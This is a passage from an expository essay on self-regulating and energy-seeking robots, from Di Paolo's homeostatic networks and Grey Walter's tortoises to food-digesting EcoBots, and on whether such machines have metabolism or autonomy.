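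To explain the differences, Stolting and Beer assumed that the parameters change much more slowly than the neurons fire. The two controlled parameters can then be plotted against each other, with one curve marking the settings that put the first neuron's average activity on target and another curve doing the same for the second neuron. Under regulation, the parameters settle near a point where the curves cross. If all the crossings lie in the region where the circuit produces the correct rhythm, regulation restores it. If they all lie outside that region, regulation destroys the rhythm even when both neurons reach their targets. If some lie inside and others outside, the outcome depends on where the disturbance left the parameters.

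This makes Di Paolo's hypothesis more precise. His robots have many more adjustable weights, but a robot can recover reliably only if the settings that calm its neurons also let it reach lights. Stolting and Beer used the map to predict which mechanisms would maintain a given network, and they confirmed the predictions by simulation.

### Was the task too easy?

Williams noticed that Di Paolo's robots approached lights smoothly before their left and right sensors were swapped, apparently by comparing the two, but moved in a series of loops after they had recovered. A robot can reach a light this way with one working sensor. The robots may therefore have found a way of moving that the swap didn't affect, without ever learning that left and right had changed places.

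Another researcher, Balaam, rebuilt the experiment and found that fewer than half of the robots recovered. Balaam also generated networks of the same size at random. Almost 10 per cent of them approached lights without any evolution, so a random search would find a working network after about ten tries.

These findings weaken the claim that the robots solved a hard problem. However, a robot also has to stop changing once it has found a working network, because a random search with no stopping rule would soon lose it. The bounds on the neurons provide that rule, and the experiment shows that a rule based only on neural activity can be good enough in some robots. A harder task, in which few random networks succeed and no one-sensor solution exists, would be a better test of the principle's limits.

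Williams also suspected that some of the networks were not regulating themselves, because runaway Hebbian change could push weights to the limits of their allowed range and keep them there. According to Williams, Di Paolo raised similar problems in 2003 and presented a simpler controller that addressed some of them. The controller mapped inputs directly to outputs, without a neural network, and behaved like the homeostat.

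### Adapting by other means

Some robots adapt without regulating their neurons. Urzelai and Floreano (2001), in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, evolved learning rules for Khepera, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to cross a black patch to switch on a lamp and then wait on a grey patch under the lamp. Its score was the share of 500 time steps, each a tenth of a second, that it spent on the grey patch with the lamp on.

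Its network had 12 neurons and 144 connections. Every robot began life with small random weights, and evolution chose only the signs of the connections, how fast they learned and which of four rules they followed. With x as the sending neuron's activity, y as the receiving neuron's and w as the current weight, three of the rules simplify to:

- Δw = (1 − w)xy, which only ever strengthens a connection
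- Δw = y(x − w), which moves the weight towards x when the receiving neuron is active
- Δw = x(y − w), which moves the weight towards y when the sending neuron is active

The fourth rule strengthens a connection when the two neurons it links have similar activity and weakens it when their activity differs. All four rules keep the connection's weight between 0 and 1, but none keeps the neurons' activity within limits. The rules operate all the time, even when the robot is succeeding.

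These robots solved the task much faster and better than robots with fixed, evolved weights. They also coped with changes made after evolution, including different sensory conditions, rearranged surroundings, and transfer from simulation to a physical robot or between kinds of robot. Each robot started life with random weights, so evolution favoured robots that could organise themselves quickly, and the same ability helped when conditions changed. A robot can therefore recover from something new without having a variable that it keeps in range.

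Recovery may not require a separate learning mechanism. In *Adapting to Your Body*, Fine, Di Paolo and Izquierdo (2007) evolved a simulated agent that kept approaching lights despite large changes to its sensors. They had not built in separate processes for quick reactions and slow adaptation. The agent reacted differently depending on how its sensors were arranged. To explain how it switched between these reactions, they had to refer to variables in its environment as well as in its network.

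Other robots barely need to recover, because the disruption does little damage. In a 2002 experiment that Williams reviews, Di Paolo let each neuron's bias b change according to τ_b db/dt = −(b + y), where τ_b sets how slowly it changes. The bias stops changing only when b + y = 0, where the firing rate is exactly 0.5, so the average rate tends towards 0.5 over time. The evolved neurons all oscillated, and none had a function entirely its own. When Di Paolo swapped, moved or disabled the sensors, these robots kept significantly more of their performance than ordinary ones did. He later distinguished this kind of robustness from adaptivity.

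The evidence from a one-legged robot is weaker. In *Evolving Plastic Neural Controllers stabilized by Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Hoinville and Hénaff (2004) simulated a leg that slid along a rail at a speed set by an operator. They reported that two homeostatic mechanisms made its controllers easier to evolve, more stable and more adaptable. Williams objects that neither mechanism takes account of how fast a neuron is currently firing. One rescales the incoming weights to a fixed overall size, and the other shifts the range in which the network expresses firing rates. The controllers were also never tested on a disruption that was absent during evolution. If Williams is right, the mechanisms may have been useful, but the experiment gives no evidence that regulating neural activity helps a robot cope with a new disruption.

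### Limits that the robot can survive without

Di Paolo's robot suffers no physical harm when a neuron leaves its bounds. The neuron may saturate and the robot may miss every light for the rest of the simulation, but it loses no energy or parts. The bounds are essential variables only because Di Paolo chose to attach consequences to crossing them. On a life-based theory of mind, this lack of physical stakes is a serious shortcoming.

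Di Paolo and Iizuka accept the point about such machines in general. They distinguish a model of autonomy from an instantiation, which would have to actually be autonomous. A model is meant to help explain something, so it can leave out most of what it represents and still be useful. They say their own models come nowhere near being instantiations. In their view, a system whose designer fully specifies its identity can only follow the laws of its design, "no matter how plastic, adaptive, or life-like its performance".

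This defence of the experiment is fair. A model does not need every property of the thing it models, and Di Paolo's robot shows how local changes in a network can restore a behaviour that no part of the network represents. But the defence also means that the robot's recovery is not evidence that it has the organisation of a living thing.

Williams argues that when a system loses homeostasis and changes its parameters, its current organisation dies, even if the machine carries on. On this more generous view, what survives or dies in Di Paolo's robot is a pattern of behaviour, rather like a habit. Approaching lights keeps the neurons within bounds, which keeps the weights fixed, which keeps the robot approaching lights. Di Paolo and Iizuka leave room for autonomy at levels above metabolism, and think engineers might be able to create it without building a fully self-producing machine.

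However, the robot's habit does not meet their definition of autonomy, because it is not precarious. The network's weights are stored numbers that do not fade when the robot stops reaching lights. If Di Paolo had deleted the learning rules after evolution, the weights would have stayed the same indefinitely, even if the robot never reached another light.

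## Can a robot find its own energy?

Di Paolo's simulated robots could keep running forever without reaching a single light. A robot with a battery will eventually stop unless it acts to recharge, because everything it does uses up charge.

The roboticist Wawerla, in a thesis on how robots should manage their energy, calls an agent self-sufficient if it meets its demand for every essential resource at every moment over an extended period in a given environment. A solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer easily meets this definition, while a person on Mars without a spacesuit immediately fails it. Self-sufficiency differs from behavioural autonomy. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity got their electricity from sunlight, but they moved only when engineers on Earth told them to.

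### Walter's tortoises

Grey Walter, who had called the homeostat a sleeping machine, wanted his own machines to explore. By December 1949 he was showing the press two robot tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, at his home in Bristol. He suspected that complex behaviour depends more on how richly a brain's parts are connected than on how many there are, so he gave each tortoise only two vacuum tubes. According to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, his technician W. J. Warren built six more tortoises in 1951.

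Walter published little technical detail about his tortoises. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland used unpublished notes, photographs and a circuit diagram to work out how they operated. Each tortoise had a driven front wheel and two free rear wheels. A motor steered the front wheel about a vertical axis, and a photocell on the steering spindle always faced the way the wheel was pointing.

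Each tube worked a relay, which fed the drive motor when it was closed and the steering motor when it was open. Relay 1 could deliver only about half as much current as relay 2. Relay 2 responded to the photocell's signal after both tubes had amplified it, so a moderate light was enough to close it. Relay 1 responded after only one stage of amplification and opened only in bright light. Together, the two relays produced four patterns of behaviour:

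| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Drive motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Closed | Open | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate light | Closed | Closed | Full speed | Off |
| Bright light | Open | Closed | Full speed | Half speed |
| Contact with an obstacle | Alternating | Alternating | Alternating | Alternating |

In the dark, the tortoise looped across the floor while its photocell scanned the room. When it detected a lamp, the steering stopped and it drove toward the light at full speed, usually slightly off course. It soon lost the lamp, scanned again and set off on a better heading. It veered away when it got very close to a bright lamp. If its shell touched something, a switch fed the second tube's output back into the first, and the relays flipped about once a second until the tortoise had pushed and turned its way clear.

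Walter's recharging scheme relied on a quirk of this circuit. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less, and a bright lamp no longer produced a strong enough signal to open relay 1. If the relay opens when gL/r² reaches a threshold T, where g is the amplification, L is the lamp's brightness and r is the distance to it, the tortoise turns away at r = √(gL/T). If the amplification drops to a quarter of its original value, the tortoise turns away at half the original distance.

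Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger in a hutch. A robot tortoise with a full battery avoided the lamp. When its battery ran low, it drove up to the lamp and into the hutch, where the charger held it still until the battery was full and the lamp repelled it again. The state of the battery changed the robot's response to light directly, without any component measuring the charge or comparing it with a set-point. This makes the tortoise a little more like a bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming than a robot with a separate fuel gauge would be.

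It is doubtful whether the scheme worked. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute repeats the usual story, in which the tortoises danced near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in. Holland found time-exposure photographs of Elsie entering the hutch, but no record that any tortoise completed the whole cycle. In a BBC newsreel Elsie goes straight to the hutch, but someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. Walter wrote that most of the creatures, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

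### The Johns Hopkins Beast

In the early 1960s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built robots that recharged themselves from wall sockets in the laboratory's corridors. Johns Hopkins APL's *The Mobile Automaton* describes the first of them in 1962. This robot felt its way along the wall with a probe arm. Once its charge had dropped to a preset level, it tried to plug two prongs into the next socket whose cover plate it touched. If current flowed, it stayed until it had charged; otherwise, it withdrew the prongs and moved on.

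This robot once ran on its own for 21 hours, circling a loop of two halls and two connecting corridors. It recharged about 25 times from four sockets, roughly once every 50 minutes. The engineers had not altered the building for it, but it could use only the few sockets at the right height.

Its larger successor, the Beast, had been running for almost a year when Hall (1964), in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself*, reported that it had logged over 400 hours of operation, more than three-quarters of them at the sockets. The staff also interrupted its survival tests. When a *Mechanix Illustrated* reporter arrived on a Monday for *A Visit With Mod II*, the robot was in the workshop. It had plugged itself in late on Friday, and the staff had carted it downstairs to finish charging and spend the weekend switched off. They returned it to the same socket and resumed the test. Later that day it left a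 socket early and wandered about in an odd stop-and-go manner, evidently malfunctioning.

### Working for the charging station

The Beast only had to stay charged, so its best strategy would have been never to unplug. Around 1990, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the ethologist David McFarland began working on this problem in Brussels by rebuilding Walter's experiment with Lego robots. Steels asks in *Intelligence with Representation* why a robot would leave a charging station "if staying guaranteed eternal life". They solved the problem by making the energy supply depend on the robots' work.

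The robot's arena contained a charging station and boxes with lamps inside, all drawing on the same electricity supply. A robot that stayed at the station received less and less current. When it knocked against a box, the lamp dimmed and left more current for the station, but the lamp slowly recovered, so the robot had to keep returning to the boxes.

Steels, in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, gives the control rules. Several simple behaviours ran in parallel, each adding to or subtracting from the motor speeds. The station had a blue light, and the attraction to it worked roughly like this:

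change in right motor speed = k · D · (B_left − B_right)

change in left motor speed = k · D · (B_right − B_left)

B_left and B_right are the amounts of blue light reaching the two sensors, k is a constant, and D is the energy debt, which grows as the battery empties. More light on the left speeds up the right motor and turns the robot left, towards the station. When the battery is full, D is near zero, so the blue light has almost no effect.

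At the charging station, incoming current cancelled the robot's default forward speed and kept it still. When the battery was nearly full, or when the lamps were taking too much of the supply, the current dropped and the robot drove away. Steels did not program box-pushing as a separate behaviour either. The lamp attracted the robot, hitting the box made the robot back off, and the cycle repeated until the lamp had dimmed.

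The robots also adjusted how hard they worked. If the station still had energy when a robot's battery was full, the robot worked a little less in the next cycle, and if the station had run short, it worked a little more. Two robots following this rule sometimes shared the work equally, but sometimes one did twice as much as the other. If robot A happened to work less, robot B found less energy at the station and worked more, which left more energy for A, so A could work even less.

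*Discovering the Competitors* (Steels, 1996) describes a simulated version in which the robot had to find out for itself that it needed to fight the lamps to stay viable. Wawerla explains that the robot tried links between its sensors and its behaviours, and kept those that raised the midpoint between its highest and lowest energy levels. Andreas Birk, who later extended the method, objected that this measure responds too slowly to save a robot that is already close to running out of energy.

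Steels thought that the robots' behaviours had become meaningful because the robots needed them to survive in the ecosystem. The robots did need current, but they had to work for it because of how the designers had wired the lamps, and the designers could have removed that requirement by disconnecting the boxes.

### The basic cycle

McFarland then analysed self-sufficiency more generally with Emmet Spier. Their 1997 paper, *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, describes a basic cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Wawerla explains step by step how this cycle traces a loop on a graph of energy against the owner's earnings. Work raises earnings and uses energy, searching for fuel uses energy and earns nothing, and refuelling restores energy, sometimes at a price.

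McFarland's graph also has a lethal boundary, beyond which the robot stops for good. The loop does not have to return to its starting point, and if it keeps drifting towards the boundary, the robot will eventually cross it even though it refuels every cycle. For example, a robot that starts each cycle with 2 watt-hours less than the one before will use up a 20 watt-hour margin in ten cycles.

Spier and McFarland thought that a robot that had to find only one resource faced too simple a decision, so they studied agents that need two. For example, an agent that needs food and water might be standing beside a spring, ten minutes' walk from the nearest food. If it always takes the nearest benefit, it will keep drinking until it starves.

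How often this happens depends on where the resources are. Wawerla reads the graphs from Spier and McFarland's simulations as showing that the nearest-resource rule did remarkably well for something so simple. Always pursuing the resource with the largest deficit generally did poorly. Spier and McFarland's own rule performed very well in every environment. It multiplies each deficit by a cue, the strength of the evidence that the resource is available, and the agent pursues the resource with the larger product.

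McFarland and Spier used this rule to make real robots choose between working and refuelling, which showed that the rule fails when a robot cannot detect a charger. Suppose a robot has a work deficit of 2 and a work cue of 0.5, giving a product of 1. Its energy deficit is 90, but with no charger detected its energy cue is zero, so its energy product is also zero. The robot will keep working until its battery is flat. Spier's remedy was an ambient cue, a small minimum value representing the chance that a charger is somewhere out of range. With an ambient cue of 0.05, the energy product rises to 4.5, which exceeds the work product, and the robot goes looking for a charger.

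Wawerla argues that a robot doesn't need two resources to face a hard decision. A robot that both eats fungus and collects it for its owner depends on only one, but still has to decide when to leave a patch that is running out.

### An energy budget

Even when a robot always reaches its charger in time, searching for it reduces the time left for work. A robot with 100 watt-hours of usable battery capacity that draws 10 watts while active can run for ten hours. If finding the charger takes one hour, nine are left for work. At a net charging rate of 40 watts, the battery takes 2.5 hours to refill, so the robot works for 72 per cent of a 12.5-hour cycle.

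If the search takes s hours, the share of the cycle spent working is (10 − s)/12.5:

| Search per cycle | Work per cycle | Share of the cycle spent working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 72% |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | 48% |
| 7 hours | 3 hours | 24% |
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 8% |
| 10 hours | None | 0% |

If the search takes ten hours, the robot reaches the charger just as its battery runs out, having done no work. A longer search drains the battery before the robot gets there.

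If the search takes one hour, doubling the net charging rate to 80 watts raises the share to 80 per cent, and instant charging would raise it to 90 per cent. Neither would help a robot that needs eleven hours to find the charger.

Real searches also vary in length, so a robot that always leaves exactly one hour for the search will eventually run out of charge. Suppose it stops work with three hours of charge left, and the search takes one hour on average. It then works for seven hours, searches for one and needs only two hours to recharge, because it arrives with some charge left. It spends 70 per cent of its time working, so in this case the extra safety reduces its working time very little.

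The Beast's energy budget was much worse. Ignoring losses, a robot that spends three-quarters of its time charging takes in energy at only about a third of the rate it uses while moving. Even with sockets all around it, it could work for at most a quarter of the time.

### Docking stations and sunlight

Many later robots used a simple rule to decide when to recharge. Wawerla lists some that returned to a dock when battery voltage fell below a fixed threshold, some that returned after a set time, and some that estimated the remaining charge from the current flowing in and out. A fixed threshold is safe only if the robot can always reach the charger on the charge it has left. Household robot vacuums now dock routinely, but people still clear the brushes and replace worn-out batteries.

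*Battery-Swapping Multi-Agent System for Sustained Operation of Large Planetary Fleets* (2024) proposes swapping batteries to save charging time. Small rovers would return to a central hub, dock without help and leave with a full battery. This would take minutes, whereas direct charging takes hours. In the budget above, a five-minute swap would raise the working share from 72 to about 89 per cent. The hub would generate the power and charge the batteries for the whole fleet, so every rover would depend on it.

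Solar robots don't need to find a charger, but they have to cope with shade and darkness. Hyperion, a robot with fixed solar panels, planned routes that kept the panels facing the sun, using a detailed elevation map and an accurate model of the sun's movement. It covered 9.1 kilometres in 24 hours during the Canadian Arctic summer.

The Mars rover Opportunity landed in January 2004 for a mission of about three months and kept working until June 2018, when a dust storm blocked its sunlight. Nobody could repair it or clean its solar panels, but a team on Earth planned its activities throughout.

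### What the energy is for

Unlike the homeostat's needles, a robot's battery charge affects whether the machine can keep running. Movement and charge also depend on each other, because the motors need charge, and a robot that has to drive to its charger cannot stay charged for long if the motors stop. Thompson's procedure would result in arrows in both directions between them.

These robots obtain energy, but most get it from equipment that people maintain. The Beast could find a socket but could not restore power during an outage. Plants also depend on an outside source of energy, so the larger difference is in how the energy is used. A bacterium gets energy from its food and also builds itself out of it. The Beast used electricity to turn its wheels and run its circuits, but it could not replace a worn wheel or a failed switch. A robot that digests its food at least takes in matter as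 well as energy.

It is also unclear whether staying charged is good for the robot itself. Wawerla treats the owner's task as the only reason for the robot's existence. On that view, a well-designed robot may sometimes do better to use its last charge on the task than to recharge.

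## Does a robot that digests food have a metabolism?

The Beast took in only electricity. Since about 2000, engineers in Bristol have built robots that take in sugar, dead flies or sewage and run on the current bacteria produce as they digest it. In *EcoBot-II*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues (2006) described one of these robots as an artificial agent with a natural metabolism.

The bacteria have a metabolism. Whether the robot has one depends on the definition of metabolism and on whether the bacteria count as part of the robot.

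### How bacteria produce a current

Animals and many bacteria get energy from food by stripping electrons from it and passing them in small steps to oxygen. A microbial fuel cell sends some of these electrons through a wire on the way. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe a fuel cell with two compartments separated by a membrane.

Bacteria live in the first compartment, in water without oxygen. As they break down food, they release carbon dioxide, hydrogen ions and electrons. Some of the electrons reach an electrode called the anode, flow through the robot's circuit, and arrive at a second electrode, the cathode, which is open to the air. The hydrogen ions cross the membrane. At the cathode, ions and electrons combine with oxygen to form water. If the food is acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, the two reactions are:

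Anode: CH₃COOH + 2H₂O → 2CO₂ + 8H⁺ + 8e⁻

Cathode: 2O₂ + 8H⁺ + 8e⁻ → 4H₂O

The end products are the same as if the acid had burned in air, but the electrons have done electrical work along the way.

Electrons can get from a bacterium to the anode in several ways. Some species attach to the anode and conduct electrons into it directly. Others release substances, such as sulphide, that carry electrons through the water. Engineers can also add a dye to carry the electrons.

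The cells produce very little power because the bacteria use most of the energy for their own upkeep, and only a small portion reaches the electrode. In *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006), Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues measured an average of about 20 microwatts per cell, at 0.35 volts. Eight such cells produce 160 microwatts, and a one-watt night light would need over 6,000 times as much.

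A motor cannot run on so little, so the robot collects charge in capacitors and spends it in bursts. A capacitor of size C that discharges from an upper voltage V₁ to a lower voltage V₂ releases this much energy:

E = ½C(V₁² − V₂²)

In EcoBot-II, the robot in these measurements, each burst used about 0.063 joules. Without losses, eight cells would take about six and a half minutes to supply that, and the motors used it up in two or three seconds. Melhuish and colleagues call this pulsed behaviour. They point out that doing nothing becomes useful for such a robot, because waiting lets it store enough energy for an action it could not otherwise perform.

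### From slugs to sugar

The Bristol team designed its first food-powered robot, SlugBot, to live on garden slugs. It had an arm for picking them up, but a separate digester would turn them into biogas. edie's *sugar and slugs power robot fuel cells* explains that a methane fuel cell would then charge a battery pack, which the robot could use to recharge itself. Melhuish and colleagues compare the idea to leafcutter ants, which carry leaves home and live on the fungus that grows on them. They add that a robot dependent on a fixed digester cannot travel far from it.

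The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* dates the prototype to 2000 and reports that its arm found and caught slugs without trouble. The project failed because the fuel system would never have produced enough energy for the robot to work unaided.

The team then turned to microbial fuel cells, which were small enough for a robot to carry. Another researcher, Wilkinson, had already used them to run a robot called Gastrobot on sugar. EcoBot-I, which CORDIS's *Waste powers autonomous robots* dates to 2002, also ran on sugar. According to the University of the West of England's *EcoBot I*, it weighed 960 grams, had no battery or solar panel, and moved towards light. Its fuel cells contained *E. coli*, used methylene blue dye to carry electrons to the anode, and used ferricyanide instead of oxygen at the cathode.

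Both chemicals wore out, and the robot could not have replaced them from its surroundings. The team also had to inject the sugar. The Engineer adds that EcoBot-I eventually poisoned itself with its by-products.

### Eleven days on eight flies

EcoBot-II followed in 2004. Its cells held a mixture of bacteria from a sewage works instead of *E. coli*. In such a mixture, one species can live on the waste of another. Sulphide from the bacteria replaced the dye, and air replaced the ferricyanide. The mixture could digest a whole dead housefly.

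In trials over 50 centimetres, the robot was fastest on flies, taking about 6 hours, compared with nearly 8 on rotten peach and over 15 on sugar. With flies and the old ferricyanide cathode, it took only a little over 2 hours. In bench tests, however, the output of ferricyanide cells declined after about a week, while that of cells using oxygen improved.

For the endurance runs, the researchers drained the cells until their output fell to a low baseline, so that leftover nutrients would contribute little. They put one fly in each of the eight cells and set the robot down six metres from a lamp. In each burst it moved towards the light, measured the temperature and transmitted the reading by radio. On average, it lasted 11 days and covered 2 metres. In the best run it covered 2.15 metres in 12 days, which The Engineer rounds up to two weeks.

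Melhuish and colleagues write that the robot repeated this cycle about every 14 minutes for 12 days. That pace fits the short trials, but they report 150 moves in 264 hours for the long runs, or one every 106 minutes. The robot must have slowed down a lot, presumably as the flies ran out.

They also burned dried flies in a calorimeter to measure the energy the robot had been given. One fly contains about 88 joules, so eight contain about 701. The robot got 9.5 joules of work out of them, slightly less than it takes to lift a kilogram by a metre. This is an efficiency of 1.35 per cent. The cells account for only part of the loss, since they converted about 16 per cent of the energy in flies in bench tests.

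During these runs, people put the flies into EcoBot-II, moistened its cathodes with artificial seawater daily for about the first five days, and added rainwater to the bacteria's compartments. The robot could not catch food or get rid of waste, and moving towards the lamp did not benefit its bacteria.

### A gut and a litter tray

EcoBot-III (2010) could do more of this itself. It fed on liquid sludge, and the team also designed it to trap flies with ultraviolet light and pheromones. A stomach stirred and digested the food, and a pump moved the resulting soup to 48 fuel cells in two tiers. Liquid overflowed from the upper tier into the lower one and drained back for another pass. Once a day, a pump that squeezed a tube, much as a colon does, pushed the solid remains into a litter tray. According to Scientific American, the microbes' own waste would otherwise have poisoned them.

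The Engineer gives the output of each cell as 50 watts, evidently a mistake for 50 microwatts. At that output, the 48 cells would together produce 2.4 milliwatts, still too little for continuous movement. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that the robot captured 1 per cent of the energy in its food. It contrasts the design with EATR, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA whose plan was to burn plant matter because combustion extracts more energy.

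EcoBot-III was tested in a heated enclosure, where it moved along a steel track between a supply of wastewater for its bacteria and a supply of tap water for its cathodes. All it did was gather food so that it could gather more. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) report in *EcoBot-III* that it ran for seven days before a pump broke and it needed human help.

EcoBot-III's movements kept its own power source alive, although people still stocked the enclosure. This is an advance on the Beast, whose recharging did not help maintain the power station.

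Ieropoulos planned a stricter test for the next robot, EcoBot-IV. The team would put it in a closed arena with maggots, which would hatch into flies for the robot to catch. They could then calculate whether the robot was living off its catch, because they knew the energy in a fly and the energy they had supplied at the start. In a later Bristol thesis, *Small scale/large scale MFC stacks for improved power generation* (2016), Papacharalampos devised a way to collect energy from stacked cells with over 90 per cent efficiency and transferred the results to a robotic test platform.

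### One mouthful a fortnight

Row-bot is a swimming robot modelled on the water boatman, an insect that rows across ponds. The University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water* describes how it should work. The robot's stomach is a single fuel cell. The robot opens a soft mouth, rows forward until dirty water fills the stomach, closes the mouth, and waits while bacteria digest the contents. Once it has recharged, it rows away to refill its stomach.

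No single machine did all of this. Philamore, Rossiter and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the energy production and the movement separately in *Row-bot*, and argued from the numbers that the two would work together.

Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, give fuller figures for a similar floating robot. To keep going, it has to satisfy a simple condition:

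energy harvested per meal > energy spent on getting the next meal

Opening and closing the mouth took only 0.2 joules of mechanical work, but the first electric motor the researchers measured drew about 5.6 joules to do it. A stomachful of nutrient solution produced 10.4 joules, of which about 2.9 reached the storage capacitor, too little to open and close the mouth again. More efficient motors opened the mouth, moved the robot and closed the mouth again for 1.81 joules. The researchers ran them on 2.64 joules, the average harvest at that stage, which was 0.83 joules more than they needed.

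The motors, however, moved a copy of the robot that contained no microbes. A person switched them by hand through an externally powered circuit, so the budget leaves out the energy used for control. The bacteria also lived on laboratory broth that the researchers renewed before each feed. Each meal took about two weeks to digest, so the surplus comes to less than a joule every two weeks.

### Boden's three senses of metabolism

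Before any EcoBot existed, the philosopher Margaret Boden separated three senses of metabolism in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998) to decide which artificial creatures could count as alive.

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist and persist. Almost anything that runs meets this definition. The biologist Tom Ray created self-copying programs that compete for computer memory, and they qualify because they disappear when the computer loses power.

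The second sense of metabolism requires a creature to have its own limited store of energy, which it uses for its behaviour and without which it stops. The creature may collect this energy or receive it. Boden thought robots like Walter's tortoises would qualify.

Biologists use "metabolism" in a third sense, in which an organism uses energy and matter to build and maintain its body as well as to act. The second sense assumes the body already exists. Boden argues that metabolism in the third sense requires a set of connected chemical processes, because an organism has to make its own molecules, store energy for times when it is scarce, convert it into a form that many processes can use, and deal with the waste.

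| Robot | Depends on energy | Has its own store to spend | Builds and maintains its body |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlugBot | Yes | Planned, but the fuel system was too weak | No |
| EcoBot-I | Yes | Yes, from sugar that people injected | No |
| EcoBot-II | Yes | Yes, from flies that people inserted | No |
| EcoBot-III | Yes | Yes, from sludge that it collected | No |
| Row-bot | Yes | Shown only in separate machines | No |

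The answers in the second column leave out some large differences. EcoBot-II stored energy but hardly budgeted it, since its circuit released a burst whenever the voltage reached a fixed threshold. EcoBot-III had to divide its energy between moving, feeding and pumping out waste.

Pumping out waste kept the bacteria in working order by maintaining the conditions inside the cells, which is closer to homeostasis than to bodily growth or repair. The robot could not have turned sludge into a new pump when one broke, whereas a mouse can use its food to mend a torn muscle.

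The long pauses between bursts of movement are not evidence against the EcoBots having a metabolism. Boden allows that a frozen spore's metabolism might stop for a while without the spore being dead, and an EcoBot's bacteria keep working even when its wheels are still.

The EcoBots also differ from artificial creatures that only simulate metabolism. Boden discusses the computer game *Creatures*, whose "norns" have a virtual biochemistry with 255 chemicals. It includes a model of how the body handles glucose, but no actual glucose. An EcoBot has a far simpler design, but chemical reactions inside it consume real food.

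### Do the bacteria metabolise for the robot?

Bacteria carry out those reactions, so it is doubtful that the reactions count as the robot's own metabolism. Without its bacteria, an EcoBot is a set of motors, pumps and capacitors that could run equally well on a battery. The bacteria hardly need the robot either. Those in EcoBot-II came from a sewage treatment plant, where they had been living without it.

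The Bristol researchers describe the relationship as artificial symbiosis, in which the robot feeds the microbes and they supply its power. Animals depend on microbes in much the same way. A cow, for example, has a metabolism even though it needs gut microbes to digest grass, so relying on microbes does not by itself show that the robot lacks one.

The comparison fits some of the robots better than others. Melhuish and colleagues say EcoBot-II supplied its microbes with food, but people had put the flies into the robot. The claim is much more plausible for EcoBot-III. Ieropoulos told The Engineer, "Each relies on the other." The bacteria eventually starve if the robot's pumps stop, and the pumps can't keep running once the bacteria die.

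Mutual dependence alone does not make the cases alike, though, because a cow's microbes help to feed a metabolism that the cow already has. They turn grass into fatty acids, which the cow's own cells absorb. The cells burn some of these for energy and build others into fat and milk. If the microbes died, the cow would starve on a diet of grass, but its cells would keep metabolising until its reserves ran out. Scientists have even raised mice with no gut microbes.

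An EcoBot's bacteria give it only electrons, which end up in water at the cathode. The carbon in a digested fly leaves as carbon dioxide, becomes part of the bacteria or stays behind as waste. None of it becomes part of the robot's wheels or wires. Roboticists at Columbia University use the phrase "robot metabolism" for machines that, unlike the EcoBots, add matter to their bodies, in the form of ready-made modules.

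A defender of the robots might do better to compare the bacteria with mitochondria, the structures in animal cells that pass electrons from food to oxygen. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, and we count their work as the animal's metabolism, so something with a separate origin can become part of an organism. But an animal cell makes most of the proteins in its mitochondria, and it uses the energy they release to build the rest of itself. An EcoBot contributes only food to making its bacteria, and they do nothing to rebuild the robot.

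Even if we count the bacteria as part of an EcoBot, they are the only part that metabolises in Boden's third sense, since they grow and multiply on what the robot eats. A living body can include dead material, such as a snail's shell, but the snail makes its shell, and the bacteria do not make the rest of the robot.

Boden's discussion of artificial limbs and pacemakers supports the same conclusion. They may be vital to the person who has them, and an artificial hand may come to feel like part of the body, but they are not alive because metabolism did not build them and does not maintain them. By that standard, an EcoBot is more like a colony of microbes with a prosthesis than an animal with microbes in its gut.

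So the EcoBots have a metabolism in Boden's second sense and contain one in the third. That is more than any battery-powered robot has, but less than the phrase "natural metabolism" suggests. Metabolism would not settle whether they think, either. Maturana and Varela held that living is itself a form of cognition, but Boden rejects this as an unnecessary and confusing extension of the word "cognition".

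### Robots with living muscle

Other engineers have put the living tissue in the part that moves. *Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles* (Riley Thompson, December 2026) describes a robot from Northwestern University about the size of a sugar cube. Conductive threads run into its two parallel bundles of lab-grown muscle and deliver current that makes them contract, so the robot crawls or walks. The threads also carry signals back from the muscle as sensory feedback, and they work at much lower voltages than biohybrid robots usually need.

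Unlike any EcoBot's motor, the muscle has cells that use nutrients to maintain themselves as well as to contract, so part of the machinery that produces movement has a metabolism in Boden's third sense. Thompson notes that the muscle responds to proteins, nutrients and other chemicals as human muscle would.

Muscle in a living animal gets its food from a gut and a bloodstream, which the animal's own movements help to supply. Lab-grown muscle normally depends on people to keep it in a suitable nutrient solution and replace the solution as the cells use it up, so walking does not help a robot powered by this muscle to feed itself. EcoBot-III did travel to its own food, although its motors were not alive.

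## Can internal needs give a robot its own motives?

A robot that finds its own fuel meets one need, but an animal may be hungry, cold and hurt at the same time and has to decide which problem to deal with first. The roboticist Lola Cañamero has built artificial creatures around this problem since the 1990s. Cañamero's *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (1997) describes an early one, a simulated newborn that lived in a two-dimensional world and acted on impulses from bodily needs and on a few basic emotions.

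### From a deficit to a decision

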